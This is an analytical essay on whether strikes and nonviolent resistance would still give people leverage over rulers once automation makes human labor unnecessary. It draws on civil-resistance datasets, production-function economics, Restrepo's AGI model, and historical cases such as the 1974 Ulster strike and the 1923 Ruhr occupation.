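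The explanation most relevant to Sharp's theory is that movements have held demonstrations when they should have withdrawn cooperation. Organizers can use social media to fill a square within days, but a general strike takes longer because strikers need food, money and some confidence that others will join. Chenoweth told the Harvard podcast PolicyCast that no evidence suggests nonviolent protests succeed on their own.

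Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) make this central to *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, arguing that movements have reduced nonviolent struggle to street protest and mistaken "visibility for leverage", while authoritarian governments have modernized their repression. In a shorter essay published the same month, they call the result an "innovation gap" and deny that the theory has failed. Both work for organizations that teach strategic nonviolent action, and Raqib heads the institution that Sharp founded, so they have some reason to blame how movements apply the theory before blaming the theory itself. Still, their diagnosis is close to Chenoweth's, and it offers an explanation for why protest has become more common while winning has become rarer.

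Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, used the NAVCO 2.1 data to test several explanations for the falling success rate. He compared campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013 on their ability to mobilize people, withstand repression and exploit the opponent's dependence on others. He found that the later campaigns mobilized fewer people and were less successful at exploiting that dependence. But he couldn't test whether demonstrations had displaced strikes, because the data didn't record methods of resistance in enough detail. His second period also left out most of the 2010s, when the success rate dropped below 34%.

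Activists may also have had a good reason to choose street protest. If fewer workers belong to unions, or employers can replace them more easily, people may march because they don't expect a strike to put pressure on anyone. In that case, going back to noncooperation would help less than Race Maksimovic and Raqib hope. The success rates don't show whether movements are neglecting their leverage or have already lost some of it.

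### Does organized labor make a difference?

If rulers fall because they need other people's work, campaigns that include organized workers should do better than campaigns of the same size without them. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell tested a similar claim in *Striking it Free?* (2018) by collecting data on whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance campaigns.

They expected union members' participation to give a campaign leverage, because union members belong to large networks of people on whom the state partly depends. They also expected unions to help a campaign survive when the government arrests its leaders or breaks up its meetings, because unions have local branches joined in a national structure.

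The results matched both expectations. Campaigns with national trade unions were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail. They also had better prospects of producing a democracy afterwards. Campaign size had a weaker record. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term, but size had no robust link with the chance of outright failure or with later democracy. (Failure isn't simply the opposite of success here, because a campaign can also end with partial concessions.)

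This is better evidence for Sharp's theory than the 3.5% rule, because it concerns who takes part as well as how many. It doesn't prove that strikes caused the campaigns to succeed. A union may join a campaign because its leaders see that the government is about to fall, and countries with strong unions may differ from others in ways that also favour democracy. Even if unions do cause success, the reason could be their organization as much as their leverage.

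That last uncertainty matters for automation because a union whose members are no longer needed at work could still hold meetings, collect money and keep a campaign together under pressure, but it could not stop production. Some of the union effect might survive if it comes mostly from organization and people still have a reason to belong to unions, but very little would survive if it comes mostly from leverage.

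Individual cases suggest that mass noncooperation can work, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China as the coronavirus spread. The government closed all but three of the border checkpoints. Chenoweth credits the strike, and a government can hardly do without nurses during an epidemic. But the epidemic also gave the government a reason to close the border even without a strike.

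In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government during the uprising against Bashir. This fits the theory well, but the campaign also drew enormous crowds, and Bashir would have been in less danger if the army had stood by him.

### How far can the numbers be trusted?

Small uprisings that governments crush at once leave few records. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study in their original article. Their data favour large, mature campaigns, and NAVCO's rules require at least 1,000 participants. Of every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded. If governments had crushed another 50 before they reached 1,000 participants, the true success rate would be 53 out of 150, or about 35%.

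Violent movements can also end early, so the missing cases might not change the comparison with nonviolent ones unless the omissions favor one side. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that they favor nonviolence, because the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. There is some reason to worry about this, since Stephan and Chenoweth took their nonviolent cases from writers on nonviolence, who may remember the successes best.

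Stephan and Chenoweth partly anticipated this criticism by asking experts about movements they had missed and running further statistical checks. Later versions of NAVCO added cases, and the overall success rates hardly changed. This is reassuring about mature campaigns, but the 1,000-person minimum still excludes movements that governments stopped early. For someone deciding whether to start a campaign, the possibility of never reaching that size is part of the risk.

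The line between violent and nonviolent is also disputable. About 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's 2020 data had a violent flank, meaning a group on the edge of the movement that fought police or attacked opponents. Anisin thinks unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, was essential to some of the victories that NAVCO lists as nonviolent. Chenoweth answers that movements with violent flanks tend to succeed less often than disciplined ones. That supports nonviolent discipline as a general strategy, but it can't rule out that a particular riot was decisive in toppling a particular government.

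Reverse causation is harder to deal with. People may choose nonviolent methods when they expect a government to give way, and take up arms when they see no other hope. Nonviolence would then look effective because people use it in the easier cases. Chenoweth replies that the advantage remains after controlling for the regime's type, military capacity and use of repression. But researchers can control only for what they have measured, and no dataset contains a reliable measure of how close a government was to collapse.

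Economists often address this problem with an instrumental variable, in this case something that makes campaigns more likely to be nonviolent but affects their success in no other way. Researchers could use such a variable to estimate the effect of nonviolence itself, but one is hard to find because almost anything that makes people less inclined to take up arms could also affect how a government responds to them.

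In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argue that the instrumental-variable models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book rest on implausible assumptions and give unstable estimates. They also found that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that modest changes to the statistical models altered the findings. They conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

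Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables for the book in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, so they evidently do not accept the broader conclusion. For now, it is reasonable to treat the two-to-one ratio as a description of recorded campaigns and to be much less confident that nonviolence caused the difference.

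For a planner who has ruled out armed revolt, how often nonviolent campaigns reach their goals matters more than how they compare with violent ones. Calculating that success rate doesn't require instrumental variables, but the result depends on which campaigns are included and what counts as success.

The definition of success can also make the record look worse than it was. According to Harvard Magazine, India's independence struggle counts as only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave. Race Maksimovic and Raqib object to judging a movement by whether one round of protest brings down a leader, because real gains can come later. That standard can also overstate success when a ruler falls but the system that supported him survives, as happened in Egypt.

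### What the campaigns have in common

Nearly all the campaigns in NAVCO tried to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. The original dataset deliberately left out the American civil rights movement and other large social and economic campaigns. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns since 1900 have pursued other goals, such as labor rights or specific policy changes, but comparable figures for them aren't widely available. NAVCO was not designed to record victories like the West Virginia miners' strike of 1969, which won a compensation law.

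The success rate for changing a single rule could therefore be higher or lower than 53% or 34%. Demands for a compensation law may succeed more often, because a government can usually grant one and stay in office. But a veto holder may depend on an entrenched rule for power. Myanmar's officers, for example, would have lost their constitutional protection against every later reform if they had given up their blocking vote. For them, that amendment was probably closer to regime change than to an ordinary concession, so the record of maximalist campaigns may be the better guide.

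The campaigns also all faced governments that needed people to grow food, run transport and carry out orders, and no other choice of cases could have avoided this. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth and Stephan found no statistical link between a campaign's success and factors such as the country's wealth or military power. This finding does not show that an automated ruler would be equally vulnerable, because even the rich and well-armed governments in the data depended on workers and soldiers. A statistical model can't estimate the effect of removing that dependence when every case includes it, so the record since 1900 provides no success rate for campaigns against a ruler who can do without people.

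## What does a strike cost, and what is left of that cost after automation?

Any estimate of a strike's effect in a fully automated economy has to come from theory. Economists have ways to calculate what a country loses when people stop working. The loss depends partly on the share of the country's income that goes to workers, and much more on how well machines can do the strikers' jobs.

### A formula for a walkout

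A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from its labor and machines. A common one is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is total output, and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. L is the amount of labor here, though it stood for the council's expected loss in the council example. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The number r, which can't exceed 1, is higher when machines can replace people more easily.

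If K and L both equal 1 in normal times, Y is also 1, so losses can be read as percentages. A small increase in labor then raises output by 1 − a times that increase. If workers earn what their work adds to output, as in a perfectly competitive economy, 1 − a is also labor's share, the part of national income that goes to wages.

When machines are poor substitutes for labor, say with r = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 / [a/K + (1 − a)/L]. As L shrinks toward zero, (1 − a)/L grows without limit and output falls toward zero, whether labor's share is 50% or 1%. A haulage firm whose drivers all walk out delivers nothing, even if their wages were a small part of its costs.

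When machines can easily replace labor, say with r = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = [a√K + (1 − a)√L]². A total walkout sets L to 0 and leaves output of a². If labor's share is 50%, a² is 0.25, so the walkout cuts output by 75%. If labor's share is 10%, a² is 0.81, and the walkout cuts output by only 19%.

Real strikes are never total. If 90% of workers stop, L is 0.1, and the losses are 57% and 13% with r = 0.5, or 82% and 47% with r = −1. In the case with the 47% loss, the tenth of the workforce that stayed on would keep more than half the economy going, which gives the owners a strong reason to bid for them.

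The invented country with the council produces 1,000 units a year. Before automation, a total two-week walkout stops all production and costs about 38 units. Suppose machines then take over much of the work, so that r is 0.5 and labor's share is 10%. The same walkout now costs about 7 units, or about 5 if a tenth of the workers stay on.

In practice, r also depends on how long the strike lasts. On the first morning, an owner may have nobody who can start the machines. After six months, he may have bought different machines and trained managers to run them. But his stocks of fuel and spare parts also run down, so a strike can become more or less damaging as it goes on.

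### Who bears the loss?

Strikers bear part of a strike's cost themselves by losing their wages, and only the rest falls on the people they are trying to influence. The same formula can separate these two parts. The table assumes that every worker in the invented country walks out, wages are competitive, and all other income goes to whoever owns the machines.

| How well machines replace labor | Labor's share | Output lost | Strikers' lost wages | Owners' lost income |
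|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (r = −1) | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Poorly (r = −1) | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Well (r = 0.5) | 50% | 750 | 500 | 250 |
| Well (r = 0.5) | 10% | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| Perfectly (r = 1) | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A rise in r weakens a strike, but a falling labor share doesn't do so by itself. If machines still can't do the strikers' work, the owners have more to lose when labor's share is 10% than when it is 50%, because more of the income was theirs.

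At r = 1, output is aK + (1 − a)L, so machines produce their part whether or not anybody comes to work. A strike still reduces total output, but the entire loss is the strikers' own wages. It would affect the council only if the council relied on taxes on those wages or particularly wanted something the strikers made.

### Why a small group can stop a large economy

The formula treats all workers as alike, so it can't explain why a few hundred air traffic controllers may have more leverage than a million pensioners. To judge how much one industry matters, economists usually start with Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small percentage change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. If an industry's sales equal 3% of GDP, a 1% fall in its productivity reduces total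 output by about 0.03%.

Firms keep buying an input until the last unit is worth just what they pay for it. Its price therefore measures what the economy would lose if one unit disappeared, not what it would lose if nearly all of them did.

In EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), the economist David Baqaee compares electricity producers in the United States with Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem they matter equally. But if Walmart closed, people would shop elsewhere, while most of the country can't function without electricity.

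Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks by tracking how an industry's share of sales changes as it shrinks. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises so sharply that its share grows, and each further cut does more damage than the last. Walmart's share falls as it shrinks, so further cuts do less and less damage. The size of the effect depends on how easily buyers can find substitutes, where the industry sits in the supply network, and how quickly workers and equipment can move in from elsewhere. Accounting for these factors almost tripled their estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks.

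The production function shows the same pattern if electricity takes the place of labor, with a weight of 3% and r = −1. A 1% cut in electricity supply reduces output by 0.03%, as Hulten's theorem predicts. A 90% cut reduces output by 21%, compared with the theorem's prediction of 2.7%, and a complete blackout reduces it to zero.

A chokepoint is a small part of the economy that halts much of the rest when it stops. Workers at one can do damage far out of proportion to their pay, but they have limited control over who is hurt. A blackout, for example, affects hospitals and the strikers' own supporters as well as the government.

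### Ulster, May 1974

The 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike is the clearest example of a chokepoint strike, but an awkward one, because the strikers wanted to destroy a compromise between two communities. In January of that year, Northern Ireland got a new power-sharing government, the Executive. It included both unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The Sunningdale Agreement of the previous month also provided for a Council of Ireland linking the two parts of the island. Unionists who opposed the agreement won 51% of Northern Ireland's vote in the British general election that February, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers’ Council strike*.

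*Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes the Ulster Workers' Council as a small, informal committee. One member, Billy Kelly, worked in the power industry and had recruited supporters in the generating stations. British coal miners had recently shown the power of reducing electricity supplies when they forced industry onto a three-day week, which led to the February 1974 election.

The strikers planned to cut power from 725 megawatts to about 400. Homes, farms, hospitals and drainage used roughly two-thirds of the supply and industry used the rest, so this cut could in principle close the factories and spare almost everyone else. The strike's political allies said that any hardship in hospitals would be the fault of the minister who decided where the remaining power went.

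On the first morning, 15 May, most people went to work as usual. Harry Murray, the shipyard shop steward who had announced the strike, had told allies beforehand that he "didn't care who went to work." By lunchtime the power stations were supplying only 60% of the normal level of electricity, and factories began sending people home. Anderson calls this a lock-out instead of a strike, because most of those workers had never chosen to stop.

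Besides the loss of electricity, they faced pressure from loyalist paramilitaries, armed groups on the unionist side, who blocked roads and threatened people who kept working. The two causes are hard to separate even at a single factory. The Irish News lists the Sirocco engineering works among those that closed for lack of power, while Anderson describes a strike leader walking between its machines and shaking his fist, after which many of the workers left. Edwards, in *The Road to Sunningdale & the Ulster Workers’ Council Strike*, quotes Paddy Devlin, a member of the Executive, who later wrote that the strike was "in reality a coup" by armed men.

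The government couldn't replace the power workers. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* reports that officials told the Executive on 18 May that the army couldn't run the stations on its own, and that two days later generation was down to about a third of normal. The Belfast strikers had more leverage because the substitutes for them were worse than those in Berlin in 1920, where an emergency technical service restored some of the lights during the strike against Kapp.

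The strikers also ended up deciding who got essential supplies. They issued permits for petrol and published lists of services that could pass through the roadblocks. When soldiers took over 21 petrol stations on 27 May, the Ulster Workers' Council announced that the army would have to supply bread and milk too, and that the large Ballylumford power station would close at midnight. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, later told the historian Gordon Gillespie that the seizure had been a political gesture, because the strikers could supply more fuel and electricity than the government.

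On 28 May, with a full shutdown expected and the sewerage system deteriorating, the head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, asked Rees to talk to the strike leaders. Rees refused, and Faulkner and the other unionist ministers resigned, which brought down the Executive. The strikers didn't get the new elections they had also demanded, and the British government took over under direct rule.

Loyalists held several other political stoppages before and after 1974, and most of them failed or achieved little. Melaugh attributes this one's success first to how alienated Protestants had become, then to support in the power, gas and petrol industries, and to the government's shambolic response. Power workers probably couldn't have won alone, and Murray himself thought oil mattered more than electricity. But without them, the strike committee, which most workers ignored on the first morning, would have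 had very little to bargain with.

### Restrepo's model

A chokepoint gives workers leverage only while people run it. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which people eventually don't have to run the chokepoints. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any piece of work. Compute is the total number of calculations that the economy's chips and data centers can carry out in a given time. Matching one unit of human effort takes a certain amount of compute, which depends on the kind of work. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute per unit of human effort matched. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes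 that compute grows without limit.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes ever more valuable. His possible examples are food, energy, infrastructure, logistics, science, defence and policing. Supplementary work is useful but can stay at the same level while everything else expands. His examples include hospitality, design, literature, customer support, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

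Restrepo's first result is that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If an essential task still required people, its value would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until replacing them was worth almost any amount of compute. He concedes that this seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that people would specialize in what they do relatively best. But an economy with ever more of one essential kind of work and a fixed amount of another would be badly unbalanced, so owners would do better to spread their compute across both.

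Some supplementary work may never be automated. A hotel receptionist, for example, might keep the job because the computing power needed to do it is worth more in other uses.

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, compute and labor no longer multiply each other's effect. They just add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labor's share of income is H / (Q + H). Since Q keeps growing and H doesn't, labor's share tends to zero.

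A total walkout removes H, so output falls from A(Q + H) to AQ. The fraction lost, H / (Q + H), equals labor's share. This still holds if people do supplementary work, because they receive everything that work produces. If the economy has enough compute to replace everybody a hundred times over, a strike by the whole population reduces output by about 1%.

As in the bottom row of the table, the machines produce AQ with or without the strikers, and the only income lost is what the strikers would have earned.

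Workers in this economy are not necessarily poor. Restrepo finds that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because people save compute by working and competitive employers pay them for the saving. In this model, workers can earn high wages and still have no leverage, though high wages normally mean that employers badly need them. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

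The formula describes an economy that has already put its compute where it is most useful. At the start of a real walkout, the computers would be busy with other work, and some of the strikers' tasks would stall until somebody reassigned computers to them. The immediate loss could therefore exceed labor's share, perhaps by a lot if people were concentrated in a few tasks. The loss would then shrink as computers took over the stalled work.

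### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, raise several difficulties. Some matter more for strikes than others.

They doubt that machines could replace all human work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, for instance, and no amount of compute provides that. But they add that this may not matter much, because output can rise without limit once machines do enough kinds of work. This makes things worse for someone planning a strike, since an economy could stop needing people well before machines could do everything people do.

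They also question Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale, which here means that doubling both compute and labor doubles output. Growth may run into shortages of things that neither can easily produce, such as rare earth minerals. Such a shortage would slow the machines' growth and the fall in labor's share. But it would give leverage to the mine owners, and miners would share in it only while mining required their labor.

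Labor's share of income might also stay well above zero if people insisted on human nurses and teachers, because people spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. But this would protect workers' wages better than their leverage. A nurses' strike hurts patients, and a veto holder with good medical machines may not need human nurses.

The most serious objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Specialized chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. But if progress in both chips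 and algorithms slowed, compute might eventually stop growing, leaving people in some essential jobs because they were cheaper than machines. Strikes would then keep some of their force indefinitely.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people for them would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI has improved quickly since then, and the study covers only visual tasks, so I wouldn't rely on its timeline. The distinction between what machines can do and what they can do more cheaply than people is still useful, though it applies differently to strikes. An owner who employs people because they are slightly cheaper than machines can switch to machines when the workers walk out, and he loses only the difference in price and the time it takes to switch. Workers keep leverage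 when the replacement doesn't exist or takes too long to install.

Finally, they point out that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not be paid the value their work adds. Restrepo's result on wages depends on competitive markets. An owner who no longer needs anybody's work and can block any change in the rules has little reason to keep markets competitive for workers' benefit.

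### The last people in the system

Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up. On the way there, some workers could become more powerful than any strikers before them.

Suppose 1,000 technicians maintain the power grid in the invented country, and nothing can replace them. If they all stopped work for long enough, they could halt the country's entire output of 1,000 units a year. Automation in other industries then raises output to 5,000 units, but the grid still needs the same technicians, so they can now halt five times as much production. Once machines can maintain the grid, the same stoppage may barely reduce output.

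Wages follow a similar path in one version of Restrepo's transition, where compute is plentiful and automation is limited by how fast new algorithms arrive. Workers whose bottleneck tasks nobody can yet automate earn a premium because they are scarce. When a program can do the last of those tasks, the premium disappears and pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that could replace them. In the other version, the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, so owners automate gradually, starting with the work that takes the least compute, and wages change without sudden jumps.

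The first version is much worse for anyone relying on a strike, because the workers may not see their replacement coming. The company developing it probably knows more about its progress than they do. Their high pay also makes their jobs the most attractive to automate, and a strike, or even a credible threat of one, increases the incentive.

A few indispensable technicians would be easier to organize than a whole workforce, but also easier to buy off. La Boétie thought tyrants survived because the people closest to them had a share in the plunder, and the last workers at a bottleneck might be in the same position. Their aims might also differ from the public's. In Ulster, the power workers used their leverage for one community against a settlement that many people in the other supported.

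### How far has this gone by late 2026?

In late 2026, economies still depend on human labor, but more for some kinds of work than for others. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) described office workers as facing, for the first time, the possibility that AI would write code in their place. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing part of their research. A strike by programmers there would presumably stop less work than it would have two years ago, although people still direct and check much of what AI does.

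Physical work has changed more slowly, and the AI boom has made some of it more valuable. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in April 2026 that construction workers on American data centers earned about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects, according to the hiring platform Skillit. Some electricians earned $260,000. Electrical work made up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center, and the United States was expected to need about 300,000 more electricians over the next decade, plus replacements for 200,000 likely to retire.

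The pay premium for electricians resembles the temporary premium in Restrepo's model, as Lichtenberg suggests, but it doesn't show that electricians are among the last human bottlenecks. A construction boom raises builders' pay whether or not machines will ever replace them.

If the electricians who build data centers strike, new centers open late and compute grows more slowly, but existing centers keep running. To stop an automated economy that already exists, strikers would need to include the people who repair its power lines, cooling systems and chips, and those people would have to be hard to replace at short notice.

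Transport workers still hold an older kind of chokepoint. In October 2024, dockworkers walked out of ports along the American East and Gulf Coasts for three days. They won a tentative agreement on wages, but the two sides left automation for later talks. The dockworkers objected to driverless trucks, among other technologies. They were using the leverage they still had from doing this work to influence whether machines would take it over.

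### AI as a replacement for strikers

Employers have long broken strikes by hiring other people. A few have now tried, or considered, using AI for the same purpose.

In spring 2024, about 3,000 graduate workers went on strike at Boston University. A dean, Stan Sclaroff, suggested in an email that teaching staff could use AI to help manage class discussions, labs and feedback to students, as Times Higher Education's *US university suggests AI could help 'offset' striking instructors* (2024) reported. Inside Higher Ed reported the university's reply that neither it nor Sclaroff believed AI could replace its teaching assistants.

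That December, nearly 500 journalists at The Guardian struck over the planned sale of its sister newspaper, The Observer. Managers allegedly used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write photo descriptions for screen readers (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*). Management disputes the details. Vogt and Subasinghe, two lawyers who work with labor organizations, report that union members noticed because the headlines looked "weird".

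Weeks earlier, during a strike by technology staff at The New York Times, the chief executive of the AI company Perplexity had offered the newspaper his company's services. He later said he meant technical support on a busy day, not replacements for journalists or engineers, but Vogt and Subasinghe reply that technical support was the strikers' job.

None of these cases shows AI defeating a strike. The Guardian's managers seem to have used it for small tasks, Boston University denied that it was a substitute, and Perplexity only made an offer. But the cases date from 2024, when the systems were much weaker, and they show how employers would begin to use AI against a strike. If software can do just the most urgent tenth of the work, an employer can hold out longer while the strikers go without pay.

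Gantt, writing as a Harvard law student, explains that American employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike against an unfair labor practice. No court has squarely decided whether an employer can permanently automate the jobs of workers who strike over pay or conditions. Courts let employers refuse to take strikers back for "legitimate and substantial business justifications", but not in order to break the union. Gantt proposes that judges presume automation during a strike to be retaliation unless the employer can prove otherwise. The hard case is an employer who argues that the strike itself has shown machines to be cheaper.

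The International Labour Organization's Committee on Freedom of Association treats hiring replacements for strikers as a serious violation, except in essential services where the law forbids strikes or in an acute national crisis. The committee has not yet ruled on replacing strikers with AI. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same principle should apply, because strikers are harmed when their work gets done without them, whether by people or machines.

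A ban would help workers in an ordinary dispute with an employer who has to obey the courts. It would do less against a veto holder who could block or ignore it. It also wouldn't apply to automation completed before the strike began, and in Restrepo's economy there would be no strikers left to replace.

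## What happened when rulers could do without the people resisting them?

Refusing to work doesn't hurt a ruler who didn't want the work. Even without automation, some rulers could largely do without the people resisting them, because they had brought in other workers, lived on money from abroad, or cared more about a territory than about what its inhabitants produced. These cases are the closest historical test of how strikes would work after automation.

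### Ruthlessness and need

In the 1990s, the peace researcher Ralph Summy examined critics' usual objection to nonviolence, that it fails against cruel opponents. *The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace* describes the standard version of this objection, which holds that nonviolence worked against the soft-hearted British in India but would always lose to people like the Nazis. Summy concluded that cruelty was only part of the problem. In his essay in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence*, he argues that a ruler can be as ruthless towards people he needs nothing from as towards people he considers subhuman. He thought most brutal regimes combined the two attitudes.

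Johan Galtung, one of the founders of peace studies, had already proposed a way around the second attitude. His 1989 essay on the "great chain of nonviolence", listed in the field's bibliography at civilresistance.info, deals with the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed. If an oppressor doesn't see his victims as people like himself, their suffering won't move him. The victims can still appeal to someone a little closer to him, who can appeal to someone closer still, until the protest comes from people he listens to.

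Summy extended the idea from rulers who are distant from the resisters to rulers who do not depend on them. Resisters who have no leverage over a ruler can persuade or coerce a third party whom the ruler does depend on. The pressure can pass through several intermediaries, but only if the resisters can influence the first, each can influence the next, and the ruler depends on the last.

In the American civil rights movement, one of Summy's examples, he thought black Southerners had little direct leverage over the white authorities, so they reached them through Northern opinion and the federal government. He understates their leverage, since black passengers made up most of the bus company's customers in Montgomery, Alabama, when they began their boycott in 1955. But the city held out for more than a year, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses, which supports his larger point.

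He also credits American voters, draft resisters and disaffected soldiers with ending the war in Vietnam. The case is reasonable evidence for a chain of dependence but poor evidence for nonviolence, because the Vietnamese communists at the far end of the chain were fighting a war.

In Summy's account of the 1953 strike at Vorkuta, a Soviet labor camp in the Arctic, the prisoners won over their Russian guards, who brought in supplies and carried leaflets between camps. The authorities then replaced those guards with soldiers who didn't speak Russian, and the strike eventually collapsed. The details are uncertain, since Summy writes that 250,000 prisoners struck for more than three months, while histories based on Soviet archives describe fewer than 20,000 strikers and about two weeks, ending in gunfire. Still, replacing sympathetic guards with strangers is a common tactic, and the Burmese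 and Chinese governments did much the same with their troops in the 1980s.

### The Ruhr, 1923

In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's centre of coal mining and heavy industry, after Germany defaulted on its First World War reparations. Germany was too weak to fight, so people in the Ruhr refused to work for the occupiers, and the German government paid them to keep refusing. Raymond Poincaré, the French premier, insisted that the German government had staged the resistance. The historian Conan Fischer, in *Arbeitgeber, Arbeitnehmer und das Scheitern des passiven Widerstands 1923 im Ruhrgebiet*, argues that it grew out of the organized workforce. The mining companies had at first offered to keep delivering coal if the French paid for it.

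The occupiers wanted coal most, but it was no use to France until trains carried it there. German railwaymen refused to transport it, removed rails and blocked lines with idle wagons, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley*. Coal companies moved to Hamburg to keep their staff and files out of the occupiers' reach. When French soldiers arrested five leading coal owners for refusing deliveries, 75,000 workers walked out in protest.

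Replacing the railwaymen looked hopeless at first. At the end of January, a British newspaper correspondent quoted in the Evening Post's *French Staff Too Small* (1923) thought it ridiculous to send 3,500 French railwaymen to run a network that needed 70,000 skilled men.

On 1 March, France and Belgium created a special railway administration, the Régie, for all the occupied territories. It began with 10,000 French and Belgian staff, soon joined by 5,400 volunteers, on lines that 170,000 Germans had run. These figures come from *L'exploitation des chemins de fer en Allemagne occupée, par la Régie franco-belge* (1924), an article in the French engineering journal *Le Génie civil*. It drew on a study by the Régie's secretary general, who had a strong incentive to make the railway administration look good.

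The occupiers coped with about 9% of the former workforce by running far fewer trains. Before the Régie took over, the army ran only 1,478 of the network's 5,025 kilometres. The Régie could at first put together just 850 locomotive crews, compared with about 5,400 a year later, when the Germans were back. Strikers had wrecked many of the signals, so staff often kept trains apart by telephoning from one post to the next. The occupiers supplied the army first and then moved coal for reparations, and ordinary commercial freight hardly mattered until September.

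An opponent who wants only part of the strikers' work done can replace them with a much smaller workforce. The Régie couldn't have kept the Ruhr's economy going, but it didn't need to during the first few months.

It still moved much less coal than the Germans had delivered before. Hansard (1924), the record of debates in the British parliament, gives these monthly averages:

| Period | Coal received per month (tons) | Compared with 1922 |
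|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 1,505,000 | 100% |
| January–September 1923, during the resistance | 547,700 | 36% |
| October 1923–January 1924, after it ended | 996,400 | 66% |

The middle figure overstates the occupiers' success because it includes 129,600 tons a month that Germany was still sending willingly to Italy. The other recipients got only about 418,000 tons.

The cost of replacement to the occupiers is harder to determine. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923) reported that in May Poincaré put the cost of the occupation up to the start of that month at 63.65 million francs. He set this against about 36 million in customs duties, fines and other receipts, and seized coal and coke worth 36.68 million, which left a surplus of about 9 million. But the New Zealand Herald's *Cost of Occupation* (1923) reported that in March the French government had asked parliament for 196 million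 francs to cover the first four months. The two sums may cover different things. If the larger one is closer to the actual cost, France was spending far more than it collected.

The Régie ended 1923 with a profit of nearly 3 million francs, although its managers had expected a large deficit. The profit is less impressive because German staff had been returning since October. To recruit French and Belgian railwaymen, the Régie had to offer an allowance of 16 to 31 francs on top of their pay and count their time in Germany double towards seniority.

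The resisters lost much more. The occupiers sealed off the Ruhr, and food ran short. *Ruhr Occupation* (2016), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, also by Fischer, reports that 300,000 starving children went to live with farming families elsewhere in Germany. An appeal by the German president, printed in the gazette of the Reichsbahndirektion Karlsruhe (1923), a regional railway authority, said that the occupiers had driven more than 180,000 people from their homes and that more than 100 had died. Supporting idle mines and factories while tax revenue collapsed also destroyed Germany's public finances and its currency.

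By August, mines could not find enough banknotes to pay their workers, and hungry miners were rioting against the managers. The government called off the resistance on 26 September. Railwaymen began applying to return on 17 October, and 124,000 applied within four days. The mine owners were soon demanding longer shifts, so the workers who had held out for eight months had to defend their eight-hour day.

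France didn't win much either. Its finances were deteriorating, and although it could replace German railwaymen, it had no substitute for its allies' money. It turned for help to Britain and the United States, neither of which wanted France to dominate Europe. An international plan in 1924 restarted reparations on condition that France leave the Ruhr, and the occupation ended in 1925. This looks like an example of Galtung's chain, though the intermediaries acted at least as much from self-interest as from sympathy.

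### Kosovo in the 1990s

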